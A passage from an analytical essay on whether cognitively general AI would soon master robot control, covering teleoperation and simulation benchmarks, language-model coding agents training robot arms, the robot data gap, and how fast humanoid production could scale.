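Robots that rely on cameras can also perform worse when something blocks the view. According to *The VLA Reality Check*, a talk about the PhAIL tests, GR00T's score fell by 22 percentage points and π0.5's by 6 when the external camera was blocked. In a kitchen, the robot's own arm will often block the view.

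The lack of touch sensors could explain part of the control gap, even though the operator works through the same gripper as the model. The operator has spent a lifetime handling things, so when they see the bread give way, they know roughly what that feels like and how much harder they can press. The model has to learn this from pictures. If Brooks is right about learning, touch sensors could shrink the control gap by giving the model better examples to learn from, even on tasks that an operator can do without them.

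Some researchers are now recording touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the force at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. The device could also improve measurement of the hardware gap, because a person can use the robot's hand directly, without a camera delay or a remote arm. If people do well with the glove but badly by teleoperation, the robot hand is not causing the poor performance.

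*TouchBridge* records the touch and movements of human hands and converts them into demonstrations for a robot. Models trained on 60 converted demonstrations per task succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 77.5% for models trained on 60 teleoperated ones. That is a good result for data that people can collect seven times as fast, but it does not show how much the touch readings contributed.

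### Control in simulated bodies

Another way to deal with bad hardware is to test in a physics simulator, where motors never wear out, cameras never come loose, and a thousand trials take little more effort than ten. The simulator copies the robot's shape, so a simulated gripper can still be too wide for a sleeve, but most other mechanical explanations for failure no longer apply.

In RoboDojo, models did not do much better in simulation than on real robots, which suggests that hardware is not the main problem. The benchmark compared 30 models on 42 simulated tasks with three experts, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, who teleoperated the simulated robot using virtual-reality equipment. The best model overall succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and the experts in 76%, a control gap of 88%, almost the same as on the real robots. The first five rows of the table use the best model for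 each ability, and the gaps are calculated from the published success rates.

| Ability tested in simulation | Best model | Expert operators | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% | 89% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% | 81% |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9% | 74.3% | 80% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 74.3% | 84% |
| New instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% | 98% |
| All five, best single model | 8.8% | 76.0% | 88% |

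Simulators also introduce errors because they model contact poorly. A simulated tube may catch on the edge of a hole that a real one would slide into, or slide in where a real one would catch. The experts failed more than a third of the precision tasks, and some of those failures may be due to the simulator or to working in virtual reality without touch. Comparing the experts' 76% in simulation with their 100% on real robots can't show whether they are, because RoboDojo's simulated and real tasks don't match.

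Good results in simulation also don't always carry over to real robots. In the simulator, X-VLA succeeded 6.5% of the time and InternVLA-A1 1.1%. On real robots the order reversed, with InternVLA-A1 at 7.2% and X-VLA at 3.3%. The simulated and real tasks differed, which may account for part of the reversal.

Simulation is more useful for changing one thing at a time. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) has a simulated humanoid choose a tool and then use it, for instance to move a ball or break ice. One of the strongest models averaged a 73% success rate at the middle level of difficulty. Adding decoy tools lowered this only to 67%, while the hardest level of execution, without decoys, lowered it to 33%. This model therefore had more trouble carrying out the action than picking the right tool.

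RoboDojo tested models on simulated arms, both in familiar scenes and in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. The best overall model scored 22 points out of 100 in the familiar scenes and 1.6 in the new ones, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The arms were the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the software.

### Whether the control gap is a gap in intelligence

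On tasks that researchers have tested with both human operators and software, most of the shortfall in success comes from poor control. Operators can do nearly everything in these tests with the same arms, while the software mostly fails except on simple, well-rehearsed tasks. The hardware does slow people down considerably, and it makes some tasks impossible, such as the dress shirt. But proponents of the cognitive view can't dismiss the failures in RoboDojo as the result of bad robot hands.

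The control gap includes more than motor control, because the operator supplies everything the software lacks. In one of the memory tasks, the robot sees an object disappear on a conveyor belt and must later pick out another of the same kind. The gap was largest on tasks with new instructions, even though these call for skills the models had already practised in other settings. Hendrycks and colleagues count visual processing and memory as parts of general intelligence, so by their definition much of the control gap is a gap in intelligence, even if physical competence is excluded.

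Imprecision is harder to classify. If a model knows where the tube should go but misses the hole by three millimetres, the fault is in its movement. Burnell and colleagues, who separate deciding on an action from carrying it out, would count this as a failure of generation, one of the faculties they include in general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude it, but they could no longer cite the quality of the actuators, since operators got the tube in with the same arm. They would need to say that fine control is a separate skill, like playing the violin, which an intelligent adult may never have learned.

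The comparison with the violin has some merit. RoboDojo's operators on the real robots each had more than 1,500 hours of teleoperation practice, on top of a lifetime of using their hands. The models had already learned from other robots, but they had only about 18 hours of training data for all 18 tasks combined. An intelligent person might also fail to plug in the charger in their first hour of teleoperation. A fairer test of intelligence would compare how much a person and a model improve with the same amount of practice, which none of these studies did.

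The models that failed were also different from the ones that prove theorems. π0.5 is a small network built for robots, and its failure with the charger is weak evidence about the intelligence of a much larger language model that has never controlled an arm. To find out whether the language model has the same weakness, somebody would have to connect it to the robot and let it practise.

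## Whether cognitively general AI could solve robot control by itself

In 2025 and 2026 researchers did begin connecting large language models to robots and letting them practise. Their results bear on the argument that an AI able to do all the mental work of a capable adult would soon solve robotics too. If that is right, a system that met the cognitive definition of AGI would lead within months to one that also met a physical definition, and the choice of definition would matter much less. If capable robots came fifteen years later, the choice would move the arrival of AGI by fifteen years.

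The argument has four steps:

1. Robots mainly lack software and data, not better hardware.
2. A cognitively general system can do the research that supplies them.
3. Thousands of copies of the system can work at once.
4. Skilled robot control will therefore follow soon after cognitive AGI.

The argument is about a more capable system than anyone has tested, so a current model's failure to control a robot may only mean that the model isn't general enough yet. Success at even part of the task supports the argument, provided people didn't do the hard part for the model.

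### Software that someone can write, data that someone must collect

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe that an "intelligence bottleneck", rather than hardware, has held robots back, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. They have a commercial interest in saying this, but the teleoperation trials mostly support the claim, except on tasks that need a different gripper or, perhaps, a sense of touch.

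The robot's onboard computer may also be too weak. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, an analysis of models such as π0 and GR00T N1.6 on modern chips, concludes that smooth, responsive humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. Even a correct command can fail if it arrives too late, as when a half-second delay lets a mug slip from the robot's hand.

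The phrase "software and data" also covers two separate problems, and the argument is much stronger if robots lack good algorithms than if they lack data. A system that thinks faster can write software faster, but data on how hard a robot can squeeze a wet glass has to come from handling wet glasses or from a simulator good enough to replace them.

Robot developers are not short of compute, the calculation that goes into training a model. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. Figure's Helix, for example, took about 8.8 × 10²² operations and π0.5 about 6.1 × 10²². (The models in that comparison date from mid-2025 or earlier.)

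Developers could increase the compute they use to train robot models a hundredfold with computers that already exist. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, found across many published results that robot models improve as compute, data and model size increase. But developers may be using so little compute because they lack the robot data to use more. In that case, the extra compute would help only if someone found a way to generate robot data with it.

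### Language models as robot engineers

The first language models used in robotics left movement to other software. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, the model chose from a list of skills that engineers had already built. When a researcher typed that he had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, it picked "find a water bottle" and then "find an apple". In Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, the roboticist Stefanie Tellex said, half-jokingly, that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck".

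Eureka, presented by Jason Ma and colleagues in 2023, applied the language model more directly to motor control. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries many movements, a program called a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. Good reward functions are hard to write. For example, a walking robot that gets points only for forward speed may learn to throw itself forward and fall.

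In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function, a simulated robot trains with it, and the model revises it after reading the training statistics. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) attributes Eureka's success to the simulator's ability to run thousands of practice attempts per minute. In DrEureka, a follow-up aimed at real robots, the language model also chose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training, so that the controller would not depend on one exact value for friction, for example. But the language model made all its revisions in simulation, before the real robot was used, so it had no real failures to learn from.

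Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) used a real robot from the start. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally with no human guidance. Only one team could use Anthropic's language model, Claude.

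The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, which the other team managed only after the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, the difference between them could partly reflect who was on each.

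In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, work without the human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. In August 2025 the model's predecessor had failed even to connect to the robot on its own. The table shows the time needed for the four tasks that everyone completed.

| Who programmed the robot | Time for the four tasks |
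|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This is fast progress in ten months, but little of it was in motor control. The tasks included reading the camera and detecting the ball, and Ilie and colleagues say that none involved low-level robot control. Claude still couldn't fetch the ball, because after getting the robot behind it, Claude pushed it with too little control to bring it back. People using the hand-held controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude very likely could too, given more time and better supporting software.

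Xiao and colleagues went further and had language models train real robot arms. The models were coding agents, which can write programs, run them and act on the results. The agents first built an automatic judge and an automatic reset for each task. People supplied a few minutes of successful and failed examples for the judge and reviewed the result. The agents then read research papers, changed the training code, ran the arm, studied recordings of its failures and tried again, all without human help.

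The arms learned to push a T-shaped block into place, put pins into narrow holes and cut a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, but they count an attempt as successful if the robot manages the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of just over 40% on each would produce that 99%. They are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and recovering from a mistake is a real skill. Still, if a robot needs several tries to put a pin in a hole, few people would trust it with a task where one mistake can do harm, such as carrying a full pot of coffee.

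These experiments support the claim that AI can do robotics research, at least on a bench that people have prepared. The preparation matters because automating trials, checks and resets is, according to *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a substantial part of any system that learns in the real world. Training an arm to insert pins does not show that an agent could set up the same kind of practice for lifting a patient out of bed.

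Checking whether a robot's control code works is a separate problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that software usually comes with tests that a coding agent can run after every change, but someone has to build the tests for a robot. It cites a comparison of thirteen AI judges that watched robots handle objects. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. It also cites an October 2026 survey that found no robotics work with independently verified recursive self-improvement, meaning a system that keeps getting better at improving itself.

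Some of these obstacles are cognitive. Judging from a picture whether a pot is upright on the burner is visual processing, which a cognitively general system should by definition do well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, ran coding agents about 28,000 times on nine simulated tasks. The agents often had enough information about a failure but did not use it to make the right change to the program. Better reasoning should help with that, which supports the argument.

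### Designing a controller and controlling a body

A coding agent can train a robot arm to insert pins without being able to insert them itself, just as a coach can train a gymnast without being able to do a backflip. The controller it produces over several hours is a separate piece of software that can do one task. Producing it shows skill in engineering, which is a cognitive ability. A system has physical competence itself only if it can be connected to a body it has not controlled before and soon use that body to do things.

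*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this ability by giving eight coding agents access to simulated robots and letting each agent choose how to control them. An agent could send movement commands directly, write a program to send them, or train a neural network to do it. The full exam has 1,156 tasks on 47 kinds of robot, and the main results come from 456 of the harder tasks. Many tasks come from public benchmarks, so the models' training data may have included material about them, but the researchers removed the expert controllers and demonstrations.

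In the standard version, an agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and usually can't start again after a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 25% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 24%. None of the other five agents solved more than about 10%. A third is a high score on deliberately hard tests for a general-purpose language model with no special training for them. This result is stronger evidence of physical competence in the model itself than anything in Project Fetch.

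But in the standard version the simulated world stops while the agent decides what to do. On 54 tasks the researchers also tested the agents with the world kept moving. Astra's score fell from 23 tasks to 17, Gemini's from 15 to 5 and Claude's from 10 to 4. The agents also changed their methods. When the simulation paused for them, they sent commands directly in 61% of sampled attempts, checking new sensor readings before each move. When it kept running, they used a program in 97% of attempts and mostly left it to run the control loop.

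On Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities and not processes, a program that the system writes during the test counts as part of its performance, even though the motor control may seem to belong to the program and not to the language model. People also leave practised movements to parts of the brain that they don't consciously direct. The system should be judged as a whole, by whether it can manage an unfamiliar body in the time available without a team of engineers or a thousand simulated copies of the world to practise in.

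A simulated football match shows how much it can help to train in copies of the environment. An agent had to control two humanoids joint by joint against an opponent. Some attempts also got a graphics processor, reinforcement learning software, copies of the match to train in and an example of how to train. When the simulation paused for the agent, 10 of 12 attempts with these resources used them to train a controller, and three won. None of the 12 attempts without them won. Astra won 10–8 with the extra resources and lost 3–13 with a hand-written walking program. A robot in a physical match would not have copies of its opponent to train against.

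Wang and colleagues also measured which advantages of a simulator matter most. They ran Astra on 391 tasks and added the advantages separately.

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact states and unlimited restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

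Restarts helped more than perfect knowledge of where everything was, most clearly at steps that need precision, such as fitting parts together. Among the precise steps at which Astra had failed, a second run with no advantage solved 19%, a run with exact states solved 21% and a run with restarts solved 36%.

With unlimited attempts in a simulator that matches the robot, an existing general model can solve about three quarters of a hard set of tasks, so lack of intelligence may soon stop being the main limit on robot control. But the gain came from repeated trial and error, and a robot in a real kitchen can't undo mistakes such as spilling milk.

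### What extra copies can speed up

A thousand copies of a mathematician's mind can work on a thousand approaches to a proof at once, but copies of a roboticist's mind that share one robot arm have to take turns using it. Each copy can still read, write programs and run simulations, but adding copies doesn't make the trials on the arm any faster.

Xiao and colleagues gave each coding agent its own robot. A single agent and robot took about five hours to learn to push the block, and eight pairs took about two, so eight times the resources made learning about 2.5 times as fast. With more pairs, each robot spent less of its time moving because the agents spent more time reading about each other's work. The agents' total token use also grew faster than the number of robots.

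Suppose that a fixed share *s* of the work can't be divided among *N* robots. The speed-up is then:

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

A speed-up of 2.5 with eight robots implies that *s* is about 31%. At that value, even an unlimited number of robots would make the work only about 3.2 times faster. This estimate is rough because it relies on two rounded measurements, and better-organised agents might waste less time. The limit applies only to a single task. Copies working on different tasks don't need to wait for each other, so a large fleet could learn a thousand skills in little more time than it takes to learn one.

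Confirming that failures are rare also takes many trials. In the pin task, Xiao and colleagues required 50 successes in a row, but a robot that fails 5% of the time would still pass that test about one time in thirteen. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a robot spills boiling water less than once in 10,000 pours would therefore take about 30,000 clean pours. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or 104 days for one robot running nonstop. A hundred robots could do it in just over a day, but they would have to start again after any significant change to the software. The pours would also have to include unusual situations, such as a cracked mug or a child reaching for the handle.

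### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and look at the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots instead need video paired with the commands that moved their motors. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, and it had taken many people most of a year to make by teleoperating robots. At that rate, matching the vision-language model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

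Nobody, including Goldberg, expects the rate to stay the same. It had already changed by November 2025, when the company Generalist AI released a model trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. That is about 31 years of data, so the remaining gap is roughly 3,200-fold. Closing it would take nearly 12 doublings, or about twelve years if the largest collection doubled every year and about six if it doubled every six months.

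Fleets could go faster. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot that works 20 hours a day. At that pace, the time needed to collect 100,000 years of data depends on the number of robots:

| Robots collecting data | Data collected per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 833 years | 120 years |
| 10,000 | 8,333 years | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 83,333 years | 14 months |

On these figures, the data gap is mostly a shortage of robots, though how quickly factories could build them is a separate question. The robots would also have to do varied work, since a welding robot that repeats one movement for a year adds little useful data. Goldberg describes a circular problem in which general-purpose robots would collect the right data but don't exist yet because that data is missing.

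Goldberg's solution is to start with narrow jobs that robots can already do commercially, using traditional engineering along with machine learning, and then expand into neighbouring jobs. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach to parcel sorting. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person to help, which suggests that rare situations can remain a problem even after long experience of one job. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to emphasise engineering, as Goldberg does, or concentrate on collecting more data.

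The weakest part of the estimate is its target, because nobody has shown that robots need as much data as chatbots. The four-year-old in LeCun's calculation has been awake for about 16,000 hours and can pick up a cup. Generalist AI has already collected 17 times as many hours of data. The gap therefore reflects the inefficiency of current models as much as the amount there is to learn.

Probably the best reason to expect a short lag is that a cognitively general system might find a more efficient way of learning without experimenting on a robot. But if Moravec was right, a child inherits much of its skill at seeing and moving. Matching the child's efficiency would then require rediscovering some of that inheritance, and it is unclear how much can come from thought alone. Goldberg co-wrote both *ENPIRE* and the study of 28,000 runs, so he does not dismiss AI that does robotics research. He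 also expects learned models to outdo traditional engineering eventually, but he questions how soon.

### Getting experience without robots

Robots can practise thousands of times faster in simulation than in the physical world, according to Scientific American. Goldberg says that simulation data is good enough for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but notoriously unreliable for handling objects. A gripper touches things at edges and small patches of surface that bend slightly, and the friction depends on details too small to measure easily. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water.

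Recent progress fits this division. According to Understanding AI (2026), a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Robots have made no comparable progress in fastening buttons or tying shoelaces. In a direct comparison by Xiao and colleagues, all three coding agents learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation, but two failed with a real arm, where the friction and the block's movements varied between trials.

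A cognitively general system could write better simulators, and a simulator doesn't have to be exact if the controller works across a range of conditions. The system would probably still need measurements of real cloth, dough and skin to check the simulator, though it might need far fewer than people would.

Video is the other large source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, roughly a third of his data gap, and much of it shows people cooking and folding laundry. But software can't yet recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and Brooks's complaint about missing touch data applies here too.

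Some researchers generate new video instead. In the DreamGen project, they trained a video model on a single teleoperated demonstration of picking something up and putting it down, then used it to generate video of the robot doing other things in other rooms. Peike Li reports on his blog that a humanoid trained on these videos learned 22 new behaviours. He stresses that success rose steadily with the number of generated attempts, which take computing time rather than a human operator's time. On the pessimistic reading of Epoch AI's finding, robotics needs a way to turn spare compute into data, and this method provides one. It is unclear how well this works for delicate tasks, because a video model trained without touch data can easily show a jar lid turning smoothly when a real one would stick.

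### How much practice a new skill takes

The length of the lag depends mostly on how many hours of practice on real robots a system needs for each new skill. A rough estimate of the lag in years is the number of skills times the hours per skill, divided by the robot-hours available in a year. A laboratory with 100 robots working 20 hours a day has 730,000 robot-hours a year.

In Xiao and colleagues' work, eight robots learned to insert pins in about 40 minutes, or about five robot-hours, not counting the preparation. If a useful household robot needed 1,000 skills and each took five robot-hours, the laboratory would need less than three days. If each took 10,000 robot-hours, it would need almost 14 years. No one knows the real number of skills, and skills overlap. Notes from the pin task, for example, helped the coding agents succeed at seating a graphics card in a computer. But the total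 depends so heavily on the time each skill takes that people who have seen the same demonstrations can disagree by a decade.

A decisive trial would give a leading general model a real arm and hand it had never controlled, and keep the tasks secret until the trial began. Nobody would build a judge, a reset or a simulator for it in advance. A person would practise teleoperating the same arm for the same number of hours. Plugging in a charger and capping a pen, two RoboDojo tasks that π0.5 failed, would be good choices.

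The lag would likely be months if such a model matched the person after a day or so of practice on most tasks that the hardware allows, and then needed even less practice with a different hand. It would more likely be many years if every new object and hand took thousands of hours again. Extra copies of the model would then shorten the lag only as fast as people could supply them with robots.

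## How quickly capable robots could be built in large numbers

A single robot that coped with unfamiliar kitchens, building sites and hospital wards as well as a capable adult would meet a physical definition of AGI, but it would have little effect on the economy. A company can copy good control software to a million robots in an afternoon, but only once those robots have been built. Manufacturing speed is therefore relevant to the practical claim about physical competence but not to the definitional one.

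### Robots shipped and robots at work

Companies shipped between 7,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, depending on the estimate. The lowest figure comes from a press release by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, carried in Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes those meant for research and entertainment. Two market research firms counted more: Omdia about 13,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), and IDC about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, put the number at roughly 16,000.

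Even one company's robots are hard to count. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to the prospectus cited in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* lists five sales in 2023 and 410 in 2024, which leaves 5,217 for 2025. Unitree had announced more than 5,500 for that year, and Omdia put the number at 4,200.

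Output has grown quickly since then. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 at 19,100, while The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) puts them at over 22,000. The research firms behind these estimates expect between 50,000 and 60,000 for the whole year. According to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 by the end of June, about twice the research firms' worldwide estimates.

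Far fewer humanoids do useful work than are made. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimates that only around 10% of the robots made in 2025, about 2,000 machines, went into real-world use. Most of these were in small trials, and Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) reports that large, lasting installations with a clear business case are mostly absent. IDC found that the largest share of 2025 shipments went to entertainment and commercial performances. WAM reports that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in early 2026, but "commercial" may include greeting visitors at a trade fair. The International Federation of Robotics notes that many humanoids in use still need a person to operate them remotely, so they don't replace the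 worker.

Price isn't the main obstacle to building humanoid robots in large numbers. Unitree's humanoids cost nearly 600,000 yuan each in 2023, but CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) gives an average of 167,600 yuan, about $23,000, for the first three quarters of 2025. Part of the drop came from Unitree selling smaller models. IDC's worldwide figures of $440 million for 18,000 robots work out to about $24,000 each. That is less than a year's wages for an American manual worker, so companies would presumably buy many more if the robots could do the worker's job.

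Other robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most of these are arms that repeat a programmed task in a fixed place. The world can therefore build precise machines in large numbers, but better software would not enable a fixed welding arm to do a nurse's job.

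### Plans for 2027

Tesla has the most ambitious plan. It began making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026, on a line that had produced cars until early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the company to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be about a million a year, or 65 times Denain and Rivière's estimate of world production in 2025.

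Tesla has not disclosed how many Optimus robots it makes now. Omdia put its 2025 shipments at 150 (cited in All About Industries, 2026), while the share of global installations given in Bug.hr's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) implies nearly 800. Musk also told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027 (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). The first 10,000 to 20,000 robots are to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" and generate training data. That could ease the shortage of robot data, but it also means that few robots would be put to work in 2027 even if production goes well.

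The Chinese market leader, AgiBot, expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The research firms counted fewer than 10,000 AgiBot humanoids in the first half of the year, so the company would have to ship at least three times as many in the second half, unless its total includes other kinds of robot. More encouragingly, AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one or two weeks for each copy of it.

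### How many doublings it takes

If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, the time to reach a target is:

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current number)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Manufacturers made about 2,000 humanoids in 2024, 16,000 in 2025 and 20,000 in the first half of 2026, so the current stock is roughly 40,000. Billions of people do physical work, so a billion robots is a reasonable target for a workforce comparable in size to the human one. Growing from 40,000 to a billion is a 25,000-fold increase, or 14.6 doublings. The last column of the table starts instead from the 2,000 robots in real-world use.

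| Doubling time | To 10 million | To one billion | To one billion, from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 years | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 6 months | 4.0 years | 7.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 year | 8.0 years | 14.6 years | 18.9 years |
| 16 months | 10.6 years | 19.5 years | 25.2 years |
| 2 years | 15.9 years | 29.2 years | 37.9 years |

The disputed counts make little difference. If the true number of robots were 100,000, the world would still need 13.3 doublings. Starting from the 2,000 useful robots adds 4.3 doublings, which would take about a year at the fastest rate in the table and nearly nine years at the slowest.

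The doubling time matters much more, and past growth is a poor guide to it. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but they call the trend anomalous because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Two commercial forecasts imply slower growth, with one doubling every 16 months. The firm cited by WAM expects 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, and Omdia expects about 2.6 million a year in 2035. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, which is one doubling every eight years. At that rate, growing from 5 million to a billion would take about 60 years.

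Industrial robots have spread slowly largely because each can do so few jobs. A robot that could do most physical work would have a much larger market, so people who expect fast growth base their estimates of how soon the number of robots could double on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves.

### The fast case

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines, perhaps built atom by atom, replace the robots. They think this would begin after AI had automated cognitive work and would at first go more slowly than that automation, because a new AI model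 can run as millions of copies at once while a new robot design cannot.

They estimate the first doubling time of the robot stage in two ways. Both assume today's machinery and abundant AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper mistakenly prints billions, which does not affect the ratio.) If all of that output went into new factories and equipment, the sector would take about two years to reproduce itself. Two years is too optimistic because human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but automated factories could also run all night. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut the time by a further factor of two to four, to about a year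 or less.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average worker would earn six times that, or $240,000. At $100,000 per robot, it would cover its cost in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owners spread that cost over many years. Doubling the number of robots every year would require constantly building new factories, and building them quickly costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

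They are right to put less weight on the second method. A wage of $40,000 reflects the current scarcity of physical labor, and each robot would earn much less once hundreds of millions were competing. The first method is weak because it averages over all of manufacturing, including industries such as baking whose output cannot become machine tools. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

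Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) addresses some of this with standard data on US industry, and also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* explains that he works from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and gets about the same answer under heavy regulation. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, so his result is only partly independent of theirs.

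Davidson and Hadshar also give inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time. They put it "on the order of a year" in the main text, but conclude "a few years" in the appendix that derives it. If the doubling time never shortened, going from 40,000 robots to a billion would take about 15 years at one year per doubling and about 44 years at three.

They do expect it to speed up, because industries usually get cheaper as they produce more. In the sectors they looked at, costs typically halved after output had doubled between one and ten times, with three doublings for the economy as a whole. They conclude that robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes *D* years and the doubling time halves after every *k* doublings, then *N* doublings take:

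*D* × (*k* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*N*/*k*))

With *D* at one year and *k* at three, 14.6 doublings take about 4.2 years, compared with 14.6 years if every doubling took one year. They take 6.3 years with *k* at five and 1.4 with *k* at one. Most of the speed in the fast case therefore comes from the learning curve rather than from the one-year starting estimate. The curve is weak evidence for build times, because it measures cost, and a factory that costs half as much does not necessarily take half as long to build. Davidson and Hadshar add that any kind of machine or infrastructure that improved more slowly than robots could hold the rest back.

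### Converting car factories

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI directs a rapid build-up of robots, partly by converting car factories as governments did in the Second World War. The group has since revised its dates for advanced AI, which changes when the build-up would start but not how fast factories could be converted.

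Denain and Rivière collected historical cases of sudden demand and reported the yearly growth after each shock. The doubling times in the table are calculated from those growth figures.

| Product | Growth in output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
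| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

A doubling time of six to eight months is therefore possible for complicated machines, at least for a few years and when a government redirects whole industries. Nobody sustained that pace for the 14.6 doublings needed to reach a billion robots.

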